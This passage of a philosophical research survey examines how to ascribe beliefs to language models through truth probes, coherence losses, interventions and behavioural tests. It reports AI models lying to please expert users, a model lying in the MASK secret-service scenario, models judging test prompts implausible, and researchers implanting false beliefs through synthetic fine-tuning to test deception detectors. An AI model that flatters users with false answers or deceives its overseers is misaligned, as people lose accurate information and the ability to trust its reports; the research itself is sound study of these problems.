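### Accuracy and the supervised probe

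Accuracy is truth charity applied to activations, and Herrmann and Levinstein make the comparison with Davidson. Accuracy applies only to easy questions. Someone interpreting an unknown language starts with sentences about whether it is raining, not about monetary policy. Similarly, a researcher starts with settled facts that the model has almost certainly learned. "Humans have free will" can't go in the test set because it isn't settled, although many people would like to know what a model believes about it.

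In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe using accuracy alone. The probe did well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but none of the statements contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested the method on sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". They used LLaMA 30b, according to their online summary, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. It stayed low even after the probe had some training on other negated sentences.

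The probe had apparently learned some property that matches truth on plain affirmative sentences but not on negated ones. Adding negations to a data set is easy, but Herrmann and Levinstein point out that other properties are much harder to separate from truth. Nearly every statement suitable for a test set is easy to check online, and scientists and most Westerners judge it correctly. To separate truth from scientific consensus, a researcher would need statements that scientists are wrong about, and she doesn't know which those are.

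### Why accuracy rather than reasonableness

Under Lewis's humanity version of charity, an interpreter would instead ascribe the errors she would have made with the same evidence and training. Herrmann and Levinstein call the corresponding standard reasonableness and concede that it may be more appealing philosophically. People control a model's training data and prompts, so they could deceive it as thoroughly as Descartes imagined a demon deceiving him. Its beliefs would then be very inaccurate even if it drew sensible conclusions from everything it had read.

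They choose accuracy anyway, for practical reasons. It is hard to know which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading most of the good text on the internet, but anyone can look up the capital of France. They also want beliefs to explain why models perform so well, and they think true beliefs lead to success in a way that merely reasonable ones don't.

The argument from success seems weaker for a model trained to predict text. If most of the text repeats a mistake, a model that makes the same mistake may predict the text as well as one that doesn't.

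Accuracy can also lead researchers to the wrong representation when the model's training data were misleading. Suppose a model was trained on one correct manual and thousands of forum posts that repeat the same errors, and it believes the posts on 200 out of 1,000 test statements. Scored against the researcher's correct labels, a probe that reads the model's beliefs perfectly will get 80%, while a probe that reads whether the manual supports each statement will get 100%. If the activations contain both, training on those labels will tend to produce the second probe, and the researcher will report that the model believes the manual.

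Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that reasonableness might be the better standard for models trained on specially curated or synthetic text. They also rely on reasonableness a little when they apply the accuracy standard, since they test only statements that a model should have got right given its training data. To choose those statements, a researcher has to consider what someone with that training would believe, as one does when applying humanity charity.

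### Coherence and the unsupervised probe

Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence requirement resembles Quine's warning against ascribing contradictions to people and Davidson's principle of coherence. If a model has a high credence that Paris is in France, it should have a low credence that Paris is not in France. It should give the same credence to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Herrmann and Levinstein also require the representation to be rich, so that a probe that works on two sentences also works on their conjunction.

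A researcher can test for coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent system's credences in "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used this idea in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* to train a probe without labels. They wanted a method that would still work where people couldn't supply the right answers, or where a model had learned to write things that people wrongly approve of.

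From each yes-no question, they made one text that answers it "Yes", x⁺, and another that answers it "No", x⁻. They subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe couldn't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, and training minimizes this loss, averaged over all the questions:

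[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". These add up to more than 1, so the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. The confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, and the loss is 0.05. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would be perfectly consistent, but its confidence term would be 0.25. To answer the question, the method averages 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which gives "Yes" a probability of 0.85. (The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues reported whichever choice made the probe more accurate.)

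They tried the method on six models and ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had trained on most of the questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after adjusting for any bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that the probe was reading something the model represented but didn't write.

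Levinstein and Herrmann objected that many properties other than truth are coherent, such as being believed by most Westerners. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) then proved that the loss can be just as low for such properties as for truth. For any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, we can set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The two probabilities then add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms of the loss are 0.

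For example, suppose that most Westerners believe people use only 10% of their brains, which is false. The pairs in this table are p(x⁺) and p(x⁻):

| What the probe tracks | "Are cats mammals?" | "Do people use only 10% of their brains?" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Most Westerners believe the answer is yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| The question begins with D | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |

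The proof shows that these probes are possible, but not that a model's activations contain the information they need or that training would find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They gave the model Chinchilla-70B film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the probes trained with Burns and colleagues' loss had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

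In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what someone called Alice thought of the review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion. In another, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. When the researchers asked about a new company without giving her answer, nearly half of the probes trained with the loss predicted the wrong answer Alice would have given. A much simpler method looks for the main way the activations vary and ignores consistency. It generally made similar predictions to the coherence method, so the loss seems to have contributed little, and both methods probably found whatever was most prominent in the activations.

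Farquhar and colleagues expect better coherence tests to have the same problem. A model can predict internet text more easily if it represents what various people and groups believe, and those beliefs can also be coherent. Farquhar and colleagues do not claim that their probes found a representation of Alice's beliefs. In the film experiment, the probe might have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice in the prompt.

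### Uniformity across subjects

Uniformity has no exact counterpart among the versions of charity, but it is closest to Lewis's demand that the rules of Karl's language be reasonably simple, because it limits how complicated the interpreter's scheme can be, not which beliefs she may ascribe. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement. If a model represented truth about cities in one direction and truth about plants in another, it would still track truth in some sense, but nobody could use either direction to read its beliefs about chemistry. Uniformity can't identify belief by itself either, since a representation of what most people think could work equally well for cities, plants and chemistry.

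In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found truth directions that carried over between topics and between some sentence structures. But Herrmann and Levinstein note that these directions sometimes differed even between closely related statements, such as affirmative and negated statements about cities. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation in 2024. As Poulis and colleagues describe it, truth varies along two directions. One is a general direction, on which a statement's position depends only on whether it is true. The other is a polarity-sensitive direction, on which true and false statements switch positions if they contain "not".

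In an idealized case, where each position is +1 or −1, a probe that adds the two together works perfectly on affirmative sentences and not at all on negated ones:

| Statement | General direction | Polarity-sensitive direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Paris is in Italy (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Italy (true) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | +1 | 0 |

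If the probe gives the polarity-sensitive direction twice the weight of the general one, true negated sentences score −1 and false ones score +1, which is backwards. This would explain why Azaria and Mitchell's probe did about as badly as guessing on negated sentences, and sometimes worse. A researcher can avoid the problem by training on both affirmative and negated sentences and keeping only the general direction.

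Poulis and colleagues think Bürger's team happened to look at a layer where the model was changing from one representation to the other. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, the polarity-sensitive direction explains about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. The two are equal at layer 12, the one Bürger's team studied, and by the middle layers the general direction dominates. A probe trained on affirmative sentences at layers 4 to 10 is almost perfect on similar sentences but has an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. Probes trained at later layers work on both.

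These later layers don't solve everything. Poulis and colleagues also used statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on a version with only two cities scored 0.57 on this task, little better than guessing, while a probe trained on the five-city version scored 0.82. The information was there, but in a different direction. Probes trained on sums with two operations also did badly on sums with three. Even asking "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement about cities made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one without the question. Their models were all small, with at most 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may be more uniform. (Poulis and colleagues report that in 2025, Bao and colleagues found that probes carried over well to logical variations of a statement, but less well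 to harder question sets.)

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the others, but nearly all of them failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on all the kinds of examples together did well on each of them, so a general direction exists even though training on one kind of truth doesn't find it.

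Directions that work for only one kind of truth also exist. Ying and colleagues found them by repeatedly training a probe on all the kinds together and deleting the direction it found. They then trained new probes on one kind at a time, and each still did well on its own kind but performed close to chance on the others. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has truth directions at every level of generality, which would explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether there is a single truth direction.

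The success with fictional truth is a reason to be cautious about ascribing beliefs. Ying and colleagues label "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true because it is true in the story. But someone who knows the story doesn't believe that Frodo existed. If the same direction marks both this sentence and "Water boils at 100°C at sea level", it may represent truth according to whatever text is relevant rather than what the model believes about the world.

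One of the two failures is also hard to interpret. To collect examples of lying to please a user, Ying and colleagues first asked the model science questions on their own. They then asked again as a user who claimed expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted it as a lie. This assumes that the model still believed its first answer, but people often change their minds when an expert disagrees. If the model did the same, its second answer was honest, and a good belief probe should not classify that answer as a lie.

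Probes for practical lie detection also need to be compared with simply asking the model whether it told the truth. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that it asked models to classify their own statements as truthful or not, including lies its researchers had trained them to tell. The models' answers achieved an average AUROC of 0.82. The best technique Anthropic tried, which was to ask a model that had received extra training in honesty, raised the average to only 0.88.

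### Use and the effects of interventions

The use requirement is closest to Lewis's rationalization principle, which connects what Karl believes to what he does. Herrmann and Levinstein require less than Lewis because they aren't sure that language models have desires. They ask only that the model tend to use the representation as it would use a belief, so that its performance generally improves when the representation becomes more accurate.

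Marks and Tegmark tested this by asking a model whether a statement was true or false and editing its activations along the supposed truth direction. They then checked whether the probabilities of the words "True" and "False" changed. A change is good evidence that the direction affects the answer, but a direction that represented only "the expected answer is True" would pass the same test.

Herrmann and Levinstein describe a better test, which doesn't require the model to state the belief. Someone who wants to stay dry in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. The researcher then shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the representation seems to have been guiding its advice. The example is imagined, and they say that nobody has comprehensive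 tests of whether models use such representations across subjects and tasks.

Use alone is not enough to show belief, because what a belief does depends on the model's aims. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write very different things. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, add that current probes seem too coarse to distinguish belief from acceptance, which means treating something as settled for the purpose of acting. A lawyer preparing a defence may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she writes and has to be fairly coherent, so it could meet much the same standards as belief.

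According to Friedman and Duede, beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptances vary with the practical stakes. They conclude that researchers need to observe models in many situations while varying the evidence and the stakes. That seems right, and probes could still help. A researcher could keep the evidence fixed, raise the stakes, and see whether the probe's reading changes when the model's behaviour does.

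The best recent comparison of general and specific truth directions suggests that uniformity and use can come apart. Ying and colleagues took 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They shifted the activations of Llama-3.1-8B along various truth directions and measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

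Shifting activations along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5% on average, while shifting them along the general direction lowered those odds by about 7%. These effects are small and came mostly from questions where the model already favoured the correct answer.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific directions. In that case, a probe could read the sum even though the model used only the specific ones. The test may also have underestimated the general direction's effect, because all the questions were factual and the direction partly reflected lying to please users. Either way, the representation that was easiest to read across subjects was not the one that helped the model answer. Herrmann and Levinstein would allow a researcher to treat a collection of directions as the model's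 representation of truth if she had a rule for which one to read in each case. For a subject with no labelled examples, she would also need a way to know that the rule still applied.

### Where the model and its interpreters disagree

Researchers validate truth probes on statements where they know the answer and expect the model to know it too. But a belief probe would be most useful where the model's beliefs differ from ours, either because it knows something that people don't or because it has a false belief that nobody has noticed. Farquhar and colleagues point out that there is no well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows, as opposed to what we know or think it knows.

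Suppose a researcher labels 1,000 statements, and the model disagrees with her about 20 of them. A probe that reads the model's beliefs perfectly will score 98%, because each disagreement counts as an error. A probe that reads what educated people believe may score 100%, in which case she would choose the wrong probe by comparing accuracy. If she decides that the 20 statements are unclear and removes them, the two probes tie, but they still give opposite readings on those 20, where she needed to know what the model believed. The validation is circular because she assumes that the model agrees with her when she chooses the probe, so she cannot use the probe's readings as independent evidence of that agreement.

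A method validated on agreed facts may still give correct readings in disputed cases, just as a microscope that works on visible scratches is probably reliable on slightly smaller ones. But a model trained on human text is likely to represent what people believe as well as what is true. The two match on agreed facts, so validation there can't show which one the method reads.

Coherence can help here, because it requires no labels and so applies to the 20 disputed statements too. It can even rule out some versions of the hypothesis that the probe tracks what most people believe. Suppose one person believes both A and B, another believes only A, and a third believes only B. Most of them believe A and most believe B, but only one in three believes "A and B". A probe that tracked majority opinion would therefore break the rules of logic on some conjunctions, though Burns and colleagues' loss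 would not penalize this, because it compares only "Yes" with "No". Coherence cannot rule out that a probe tracks the beliefs of a single consistent person, or what is true in a consistent story.

Interventions can add to what a probe shows, because their evidence comes from the model's behavior rather than from whether a statement matches a label. The researcher needs a task where truth and common opinion call for different answers. She might ask the model to design a bridge that will stand, and separately to predict what engineers would say in a survey. If pushing the activations along a direction changes only the design, that direction is unlikely to represent what engineers believe, and if it changes only the prediction, the direction is unlikely to represent the model's own belief about bridges.

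But this test assumes that the model is trying to design a bridge that will stand. If it is trying to produce a design that engineers will approve, its representation of their opinion will also guide the design, and the researcher could mistake that representation for the model's belief. She therefore has to assume something about the model's desires, as Lewis expected. Even if the intervention works for bridges, Ying and colleagues' results give her reason to repeat it for each new subject.

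Some disagreements can also be settled later. A researcher could record a probe's readings on open questions, such as the results of experiments not yet run, along with experts' predictions. If the probe turned out to be right in most cases where it differed from the experts, it could not just be reading expert opinion. That would be evidence that it reads something the model knows, and the researcher wouldn't need to have known the answers in advance. But the test would be much less useful for a model that had learned false beliefs from its training data. A probe that read those beliefs correctly would often be wrong where it differed from the experts, and the researcher might discard it.

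## Inferring beliefs from a network's behaviour

Interpretationists avoid the problem of labels by asking which beliefs would best predict what a model does. A researcher can test those predictions without knowing whether the ascribed beliefs are true.

### The intentional stance

Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. An interpreter treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires would fit what it has done so far, and uses them to predict what it will do next. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adopt a pragmatic version in which a system has a belief insofar as treating it as an agent with that belief helps us predict what it does. In their example, a programmer notices that the chatbot Gemini is confused because it thinks she is using virtualenv, a tool for managing software packages,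 when she is using another tool, poetry. Ascribing this false belief to Gemini helps her get better answers, because she can correct it in her prompt and try again.

The stance can also describe habits that have no single internal state behind them. For example, a chess program may often win pieces with a discovered attack, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can prepare for this habit even if the program has no feature for discovered attacks and finds each one separately through search.

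Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied interpretationism to language models in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) quotes their definition, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. The definition applies the principle of charity by including rationality in the hypothesis. It sets an unspecified threshold for predictive success, whereas on Smith and colleagues' version a system can have a belief to a greater or lesser extent.

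Both versions require some idea of what the system wants. Given a system's beliefs, desires and actions, if we know two of the three, we can often make a good guess at the third. Biologists can usually assume that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, so they can infer its beliefs from what it does. Smith and colleagues point out that nobody has a similar list of goals for language models. In a plain conversation, it is also hard to separate what a model does from what it says, because both are text.

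Earlier researchers mostly inferred a model's beliefs from its answers to questions. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, counted a model as believing whatever it consistently answered. A model that agreed that birds have wings and that a blackbird is a bird had coherent beliefs only if it also agreed that blackbirds have wings. Larger models tended to be somewhat more coherent, but there was no clear trend.

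They also had a test for aims. Suppose a user reports a heart attack and the model tells him to call an ambulance. If the model intended him to get an ambulance, its advice should change once he says one is on the way. It might then tell him to take an aspirin. This gives some evidence about the model's desires, but only about outcomes that the researcher has thought of and can describe to the model.

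### Sixteen answers from one credence

Smolin and Wilder test the interpretationist's hypothesis much more directly. They ask whether a single number, interpreted as a credence, can predict how a model will answer many different questions about the same case. They used nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, and 500 cases in each of three domains:

- Kidney disease: does a patient, described by age, weight, medical history and so on, have chronic kidney disease?
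- Werewolf: in a game where some players secretly have the role of werewolf, is a particular player one of them? The model sees what one of the other, non-werewolf players could see.
- Social science: which of two versions of a survey experiment produced the higher average response?

For each case, they asked for 16 outputs. In the kidney domain, these were:

| Output | Number | What the model has to do |
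|---|---|---|
| Numerical probability | 1 | Estimate the probability of disease |
| Rough likelihood | 2 | Pick a phrase such as "somewhat likely", or pick one of five probability ranges |
| Plain decision | 1 | Recommend screening or not |
| Threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3% |
| Costs | 4 | Decide when missing a case is 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as bad as screening a healthy patient |
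| Bet | 4 | Accept or decline a bet that gains 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise |

The last three kinds of question are equivalent for an agent that maximizes expected points. If its credence is z, a bet that gains r points or loses 1 has an expected value of zr − (1 − z), which is positive when z is greater than 1/(r + 1). The agent should therefore take a bet that gains 2 points or loses 1 when z is above 1/3. It should use the same threshold for screening if missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm.

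Smolin and Wilder fitted a statistical model to most of the cases and tested it on the rest. For each test case, they inferred z from some of the language model's answers and predicted the others. In one version, they used the three answers about probability to predict the 13 decisions, and in the other they did the reverse. If a language model's answers suggest a credence of 0.15 for a patient, it should recommend screening at thresholds of 5% and 10% but not at 20% or 33.3%. It should also accept the bets that gain 19 or 9 points and decline the other two.

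The predictions were good for the most capable models, with a concordance between 0.8 and 0.95, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Concordance is a version of AUROC that also covers answers with more than two possible values. The predictions were much worse for weaker models, which were more likely to act when their inferred credence was higher, but only loosely. The strongest models came close to following a rule of acting whenever z passed a fixed threshold.

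The statistical model's accuracy may have depended on having training data that showed how each language model tended to answer each question in other cases. Smolin and Wilder therefore trained it on two of the three equivalent kinds of decision and tested it on the third, did the same with the three domains, or did both at once. For the best language models, the AUROC stayed close to 1 and the predictions still accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker language models, the predictions were much less accurate than the original ones.

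Two further results support reading z as one credence. Giving each case a second hidden number didn't detectably improve the predictions, though it should have if the models had been using one estimate for talking and another for choosing. For the best models, predictions from the numerical answer alone had over 90% of the above-chance accuracy of predictions from all the other answers combined. Asking a capable model for a probability is therefore a good way to learn the number that predicts its other answers.

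### What the decision formula assumes

For the stricter tests, Smolin and Wilder used this formula for the probability that a model acts, for example by recommending screening:

logit P(act) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)], where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).

Here τ is the threshold that the instructions imply, α measures a general leaning towards or against acting, and β measures how closely the choice follows the credence.

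For example, a model might have a credence of 0.6 and a threshold of 1/3, with α = 0 and β = 2. In odds, the credence is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and the threshold is 0.5, so the credence is 3 times the threshold. Multiplying the difference in logits by 2 squares this ratio, so the odds of acting are 9 to 1 and the model acts 90% of the time. If β were 0, it would act half the time whatever it believed. If β were very large, it would almost always act when its credence was above the threshold and almost never when it was below.

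This helps answer Smolin and Wilder's question of whether a model lacks coherent beliefs if it gives an event a 60% probability but declines a bet on it at two to one. With these values, the model would decline one such bet in ten, so a single refusal is very weak evidence of incoherence. An interpreter needs to check whether the model refuses less often as its credence rises.

The formula treats the model as approximately rational in three ways. First, everything the model takes into account about whether the patient is ill has to affect its choice through z. Second, β has to be positive, so a model that is more confident of disease must be more inclined to screen. This is partly a charitable assumption about desires, namely that the model would rather screen sick patients than healthy ones. Third, α and β are the same for thresholds, costs and bets, so only the implied threshold should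 matter. People often fail this last condition, and Smolin and Wilder accept that a model that is more reluctant to bet might be risk-averse rather than irrational.

As well as rationality, Smolin and Wilder charitably assume sincerity, meaning that the probability a model reports is, on average, its credence. Without this assumption, the model's actions would not determine its credence. Suppose that its credence is 0.75, which is odds of 3, and that it has a general reluctance to act that divides its odds of acting by 4 (α = −log 4). The odds of acting are then (3/0.5)² / 4 = 9, the same as for a credence of 0.6 with no reluctance. Changing the threshold won't separate the two interpretations, because doubling the odds of every credence multiplies the odds of acting by 4 at every threshold, and the reluctance cancels this. The two logs for the window device raised the same problem. Smolin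 and Wilder solve it by trusting the report. If the model reports 0.6, they take z to be about 0.6, and the reluctance disappears.

The method does not need to assume that the model is right. If a model thought that old age protected people from kidney disease, and reported and acted accordingly, a single z per patient would predict its answers just as well. This is an advantage over choosing a probe by its accuracy, because the method can in principle find a false belief that nobody has noticed. The data can also count against the assumption of coherence, as they did for the weaker models. The assumptions of sincerity and ordinary aims are harder to refute with data, because a model that believed the opposite of what it reported, and wanted all its decisions to turn out badly, could give the same 16 answers.

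Smolin and Wilder write that even weaker models can be usefully described as having degrees of belief, though perhaps not in the form of probabilities, because their confidence thresholds shift with the wording. Many needed more confidence to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction. But Smolin and Wilder also write that early models are not necessarily productively viewed as having beliefs. The two conclusions are hard to combine, but they don't conflict on Smith and colleagues' version of interpretationism, where weaker models have beliefs to a lesser extent. Goldstein and Lederman's definition requires a cut-off, which the experiments don't supply.

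The experiments are also narrow. Every question had two possible answers, every decision stood alone, and no threshold was higher than a third, so the experiments didn't test whether a model holds back when it should act only if nearly certain. Smolin and Wilder kept only cases where they could read all 16 answers, which removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. Every prompt also asked the model to reason before answering, so a capable model could write down an estimate, compare it with the stated threshold and answer correctly each time. That is a good way to act on a belief, but the experiments don't show whether the same estimate would affect what the model does when nobody has mentioned kidney disease.

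### Facts that researchers implant

Another way to check a method of ascribing beliefs is to test it on a belief that someone has deliberately put into the model. In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers train a model on many generated documents about a fictional world in which some false statement is true, in the hope that the model comes to believe the statement. In 2025, Slocum and colleagues examined how deep such beliefs go by looking at how general and robust they are and how the model represents them internally.

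Suppose researchers implant in a model the false fact that a bridge opened in 1990, when it opened in 1930. If the belief is general, the model should use the 1990 date when asked how soon the bridge will need repairs, and not only when asked when it opened. If the belief is robust, the model should keep it when a user insists, without evidence, that the date is wrong. And if the model represents the date as it represents other things it believes, a probe that works on ordinary facts should classify the false claim as true.

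According to Smith and colleagues, Slocum's team found that the method only sometimes implants a belief, and fails more often with implausible facts. Smith and colleagues had hoped to use implanted beliefs as known examples for testing deception detectors, but gave up because a researcher still has to check whether the model believes the implanted fact, and can only do so in the ways she would check any other belief.

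That seems right, but implanted facts can still help distinguish a probe for what the model believes from a probe for what most people believe, a problem raised in the previous section. The two probes give the same readings on ordinary facts, but they should differ on the claim that the bridge opened in 1990, because almost nobody believes it. The researcher would still have to rule out that the probe is detecting claims in the training documents.

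Implanted beliefs can also show up in a model's actions when the model doesn't state them. Cywiński and colleagues trained models to act on an assumption about the user's gender without revealing it directly. An interpreter could find this belief by observing how the model treats different users, though questions alone might not reveal it.

### Role play and changing contexts

Nobody ascribes Macbeth's beliefs to the actor who speaks his lines. Language models also take on roles readily, often because a researcher has assigned them one to test them.

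Smith and colleagues discuss an example from MASK, a 2025 test of honesty. The prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. The agent has reason to hide a recent security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own straight posture and steady gaze, then gave the President its word that all the documents were safe. This is a lie under MASK's rules, but the stage directions suggest that Gemini was writing fiction, and writing a character who lies is not lying.

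Smith and colleagues showed several Google models the MASK prompts and asked whether such prompts were likely to come up in real use. Most of the models found most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than a set of prompts from real applications. When asked to guess the job of each MASK prompt's writer, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often said AI safety researcher. These results don't prove that the models doubted the scenarios from the start, because the questions may have prompted the doubt.

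When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, Smith and colleagues found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, telling the model that it could stop role-playing was almost always enough. They suggest that the Qwen prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, it would be a mistake to label "I am Qwen" as a lie, since Gemini would be saying what it believed.

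They considered the possibility that Gemini was only obeying its instructions, and rejected it because "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect. This is good evidence, but perhaps not decisive. Gemini may have learned that it should maintain an identity a developer assigns but can drop one it is only asked to pretend to have. Its persistence could therefore reflect either a firm belief or a firm commitment to a role. A useful further test would be a task where being Qwen rather than Gemini makes a practical difference, such as choosing which company's technical manual to follow for a problem with itself.

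A model's beliefs can also seem to change gradually during a conversation. Friedman and Duede describe an experiment in which Geng and colleagues asked models about moral and political matters, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice, such as which kind of cutlery to use. The models then read documents, did research or took part in a debate. Afterwards, both their stated opinions and their choices had often shifted. Unlike a person whose opinions change after an afternoon of reading, a chatbot without memory usually loses the change when the next conversation begins.

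### Which entity has the belief

If a model ends one conversation opposed to single-use plastics and another in favour of them, it isn't clear which belief, if any, we should ascribe to it. Smolin and Wilder distinguish three things that could hold the belief: the model, meaning one set of weights; an instance, meaning those weights together with the text of one conversation; or something in between, such as the model while it adopts a particular persona.

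Goldstein and Levinstein consider two ways to make sense of a model whose behaviour varies between conversations. The first is to treat each conversation as a separate agent. If a model writes poetry on Monday and plays chess on Tuesday, the chess player wants to win and has no interest in poetry, and its beliefs and desires explain its moves well enough. The second is to treat the model as one agent with the same goal in every conversation, such as pleasing the user, and to explain its varying statements by the fact that it doesn't always say what it believes. On this view, contradictory answers are evidence that the model lies, not that it lacks beliefs.

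Smolin and Wilder measured how much the difference between a model and its instances matters. They took 30 cases from each domain and asked a model to reason about each case five separate times without giving a number. From each of the five pieces of reasoning, they then asked five separate times for a probability. The reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case. If beliefs belonged entirely to the weights, it should not matter which piece of reasoning an answer followed. For example, if the averages for the five pieces of reasoning have a variance of 0.01, and the answers that follow any one piece also have a variance of 0.01, then the reasoning's share is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01), or half.

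They also tried to predict a model's decisions after one piece of reasoning from the probabilities it reported after another, and the other way round. These predictions were clearly better than chance, so instances of the same model tend to share beliefs. Predictions were generally better still, sometimes by a lot, when the decisions and reports followed the same piece of reasoning. They ran these tests on only two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, and did not compare personas.

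People also reach different conclusions when they think about a hard case on different days, and we still count each of them as one person. But a person follows only one line of thought at a time and can later remember and correct it. A network can run hundreds of conversations at once. An instance that has decided that a player is a werewolf normally has no effect on one that has decided she isn't, and nothing acts on both conclusions.

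It therefore seems reasonable to ascribe a belief to the model or to a single instance depending on what we want to predict. "The model believes that Paris is in France" is useful because nearly every instance will act on that belief. But one instance may believe that Jamie is a werewolf while another doesn't, even though both have seen the same transcript. For beliefs like this, the most we can say about the model is how often its instances reach that conclusion.

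Coding agents can write a plan, carry it out over many steps and revise it when a test fails. Goldstein and Levinstein think an interpretationist would naturally describe this behaviour using beliefs, desires and intentions. They point out, though, that the goals come from the user's prompt and that current agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones. An agent with a permanent memory would more plausibly count as a single believer, because its conclusions from one task could guide what it did in the next.

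### Separating belief from acceptance

Even within one conversation, predictable behaviour may come from something weaker than belief. Friedman and Duede hypothesise that models merely accept statements, as a lawyer accepts that her client is innocent. If so, both behavioural methods and probes may be detecting acceptance rather than belief.

Smolin and Wilder's results bear on this hypothesis, though they weren't trying to test it. In their questions, a missed case of kidney disease was between 2 and 19 times as bad as a false alarm. As missed cases became worse relative to false alarms, a model that only accepted things for practical purposes might shift towards treating the patient as ill by more than the difference in harm justifies. Its fitted thresholds would then differ from the instructed ones. For the strongest models, the two were close.

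This is some evidence for belief, but the stakes were only numbers in a prompt. The lawyer also accepts her client's innocence because of her role rather than any particular stakes, and she would go on accepting it through any number of bets made on her client's behalf. To find out whether a model is like her, a researcher would have to keep the evidence the same and change the role, for example by presenting the same patient's details to the model as a doctor, as an insurer and as a researcher who wants only an accurate forecast.

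If the answers did change, they could still be beliefs rather than acceptances. Friedman and Duede mention the view that belief can be fragmented, with a person having access to different beliefs in different situations. Someone may type her password easily at her desk but be unable to recite it at dinner. A fragmented believer's answers should vary with what reminds her of what she knows, whereas the answers of someone who merely accepts a claim should vary with her purposes.

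### Behaviour first, and the problem of strategic answers

Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should study a model's behaviour in many settings before looking inside it. They borrow the argument from neuroscience, where Krakauer and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. One has to see birds flying and notice that they flap their wings before it makes sense to ask what a feather contributes.

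A language model's equivalent of a habitat is a conversation. Friedman and Duede suggest varying four parts of it: the model's training and fixed instructions, the prompt, the tools available, and how much earlier text the model can draw on. They want the tests to be severe, meaning that a model without the capacity being tested would almost certainly fail. They think researchers can often answer practical questions this way without deciding whether models have beliefs. In one of their examples, Sui and colleagues found that hallucinated answers tend to be more story-like than accurate ones. Someone checking a model's output can therefore look more closely at unusually story-like passages without needing a truth direction.

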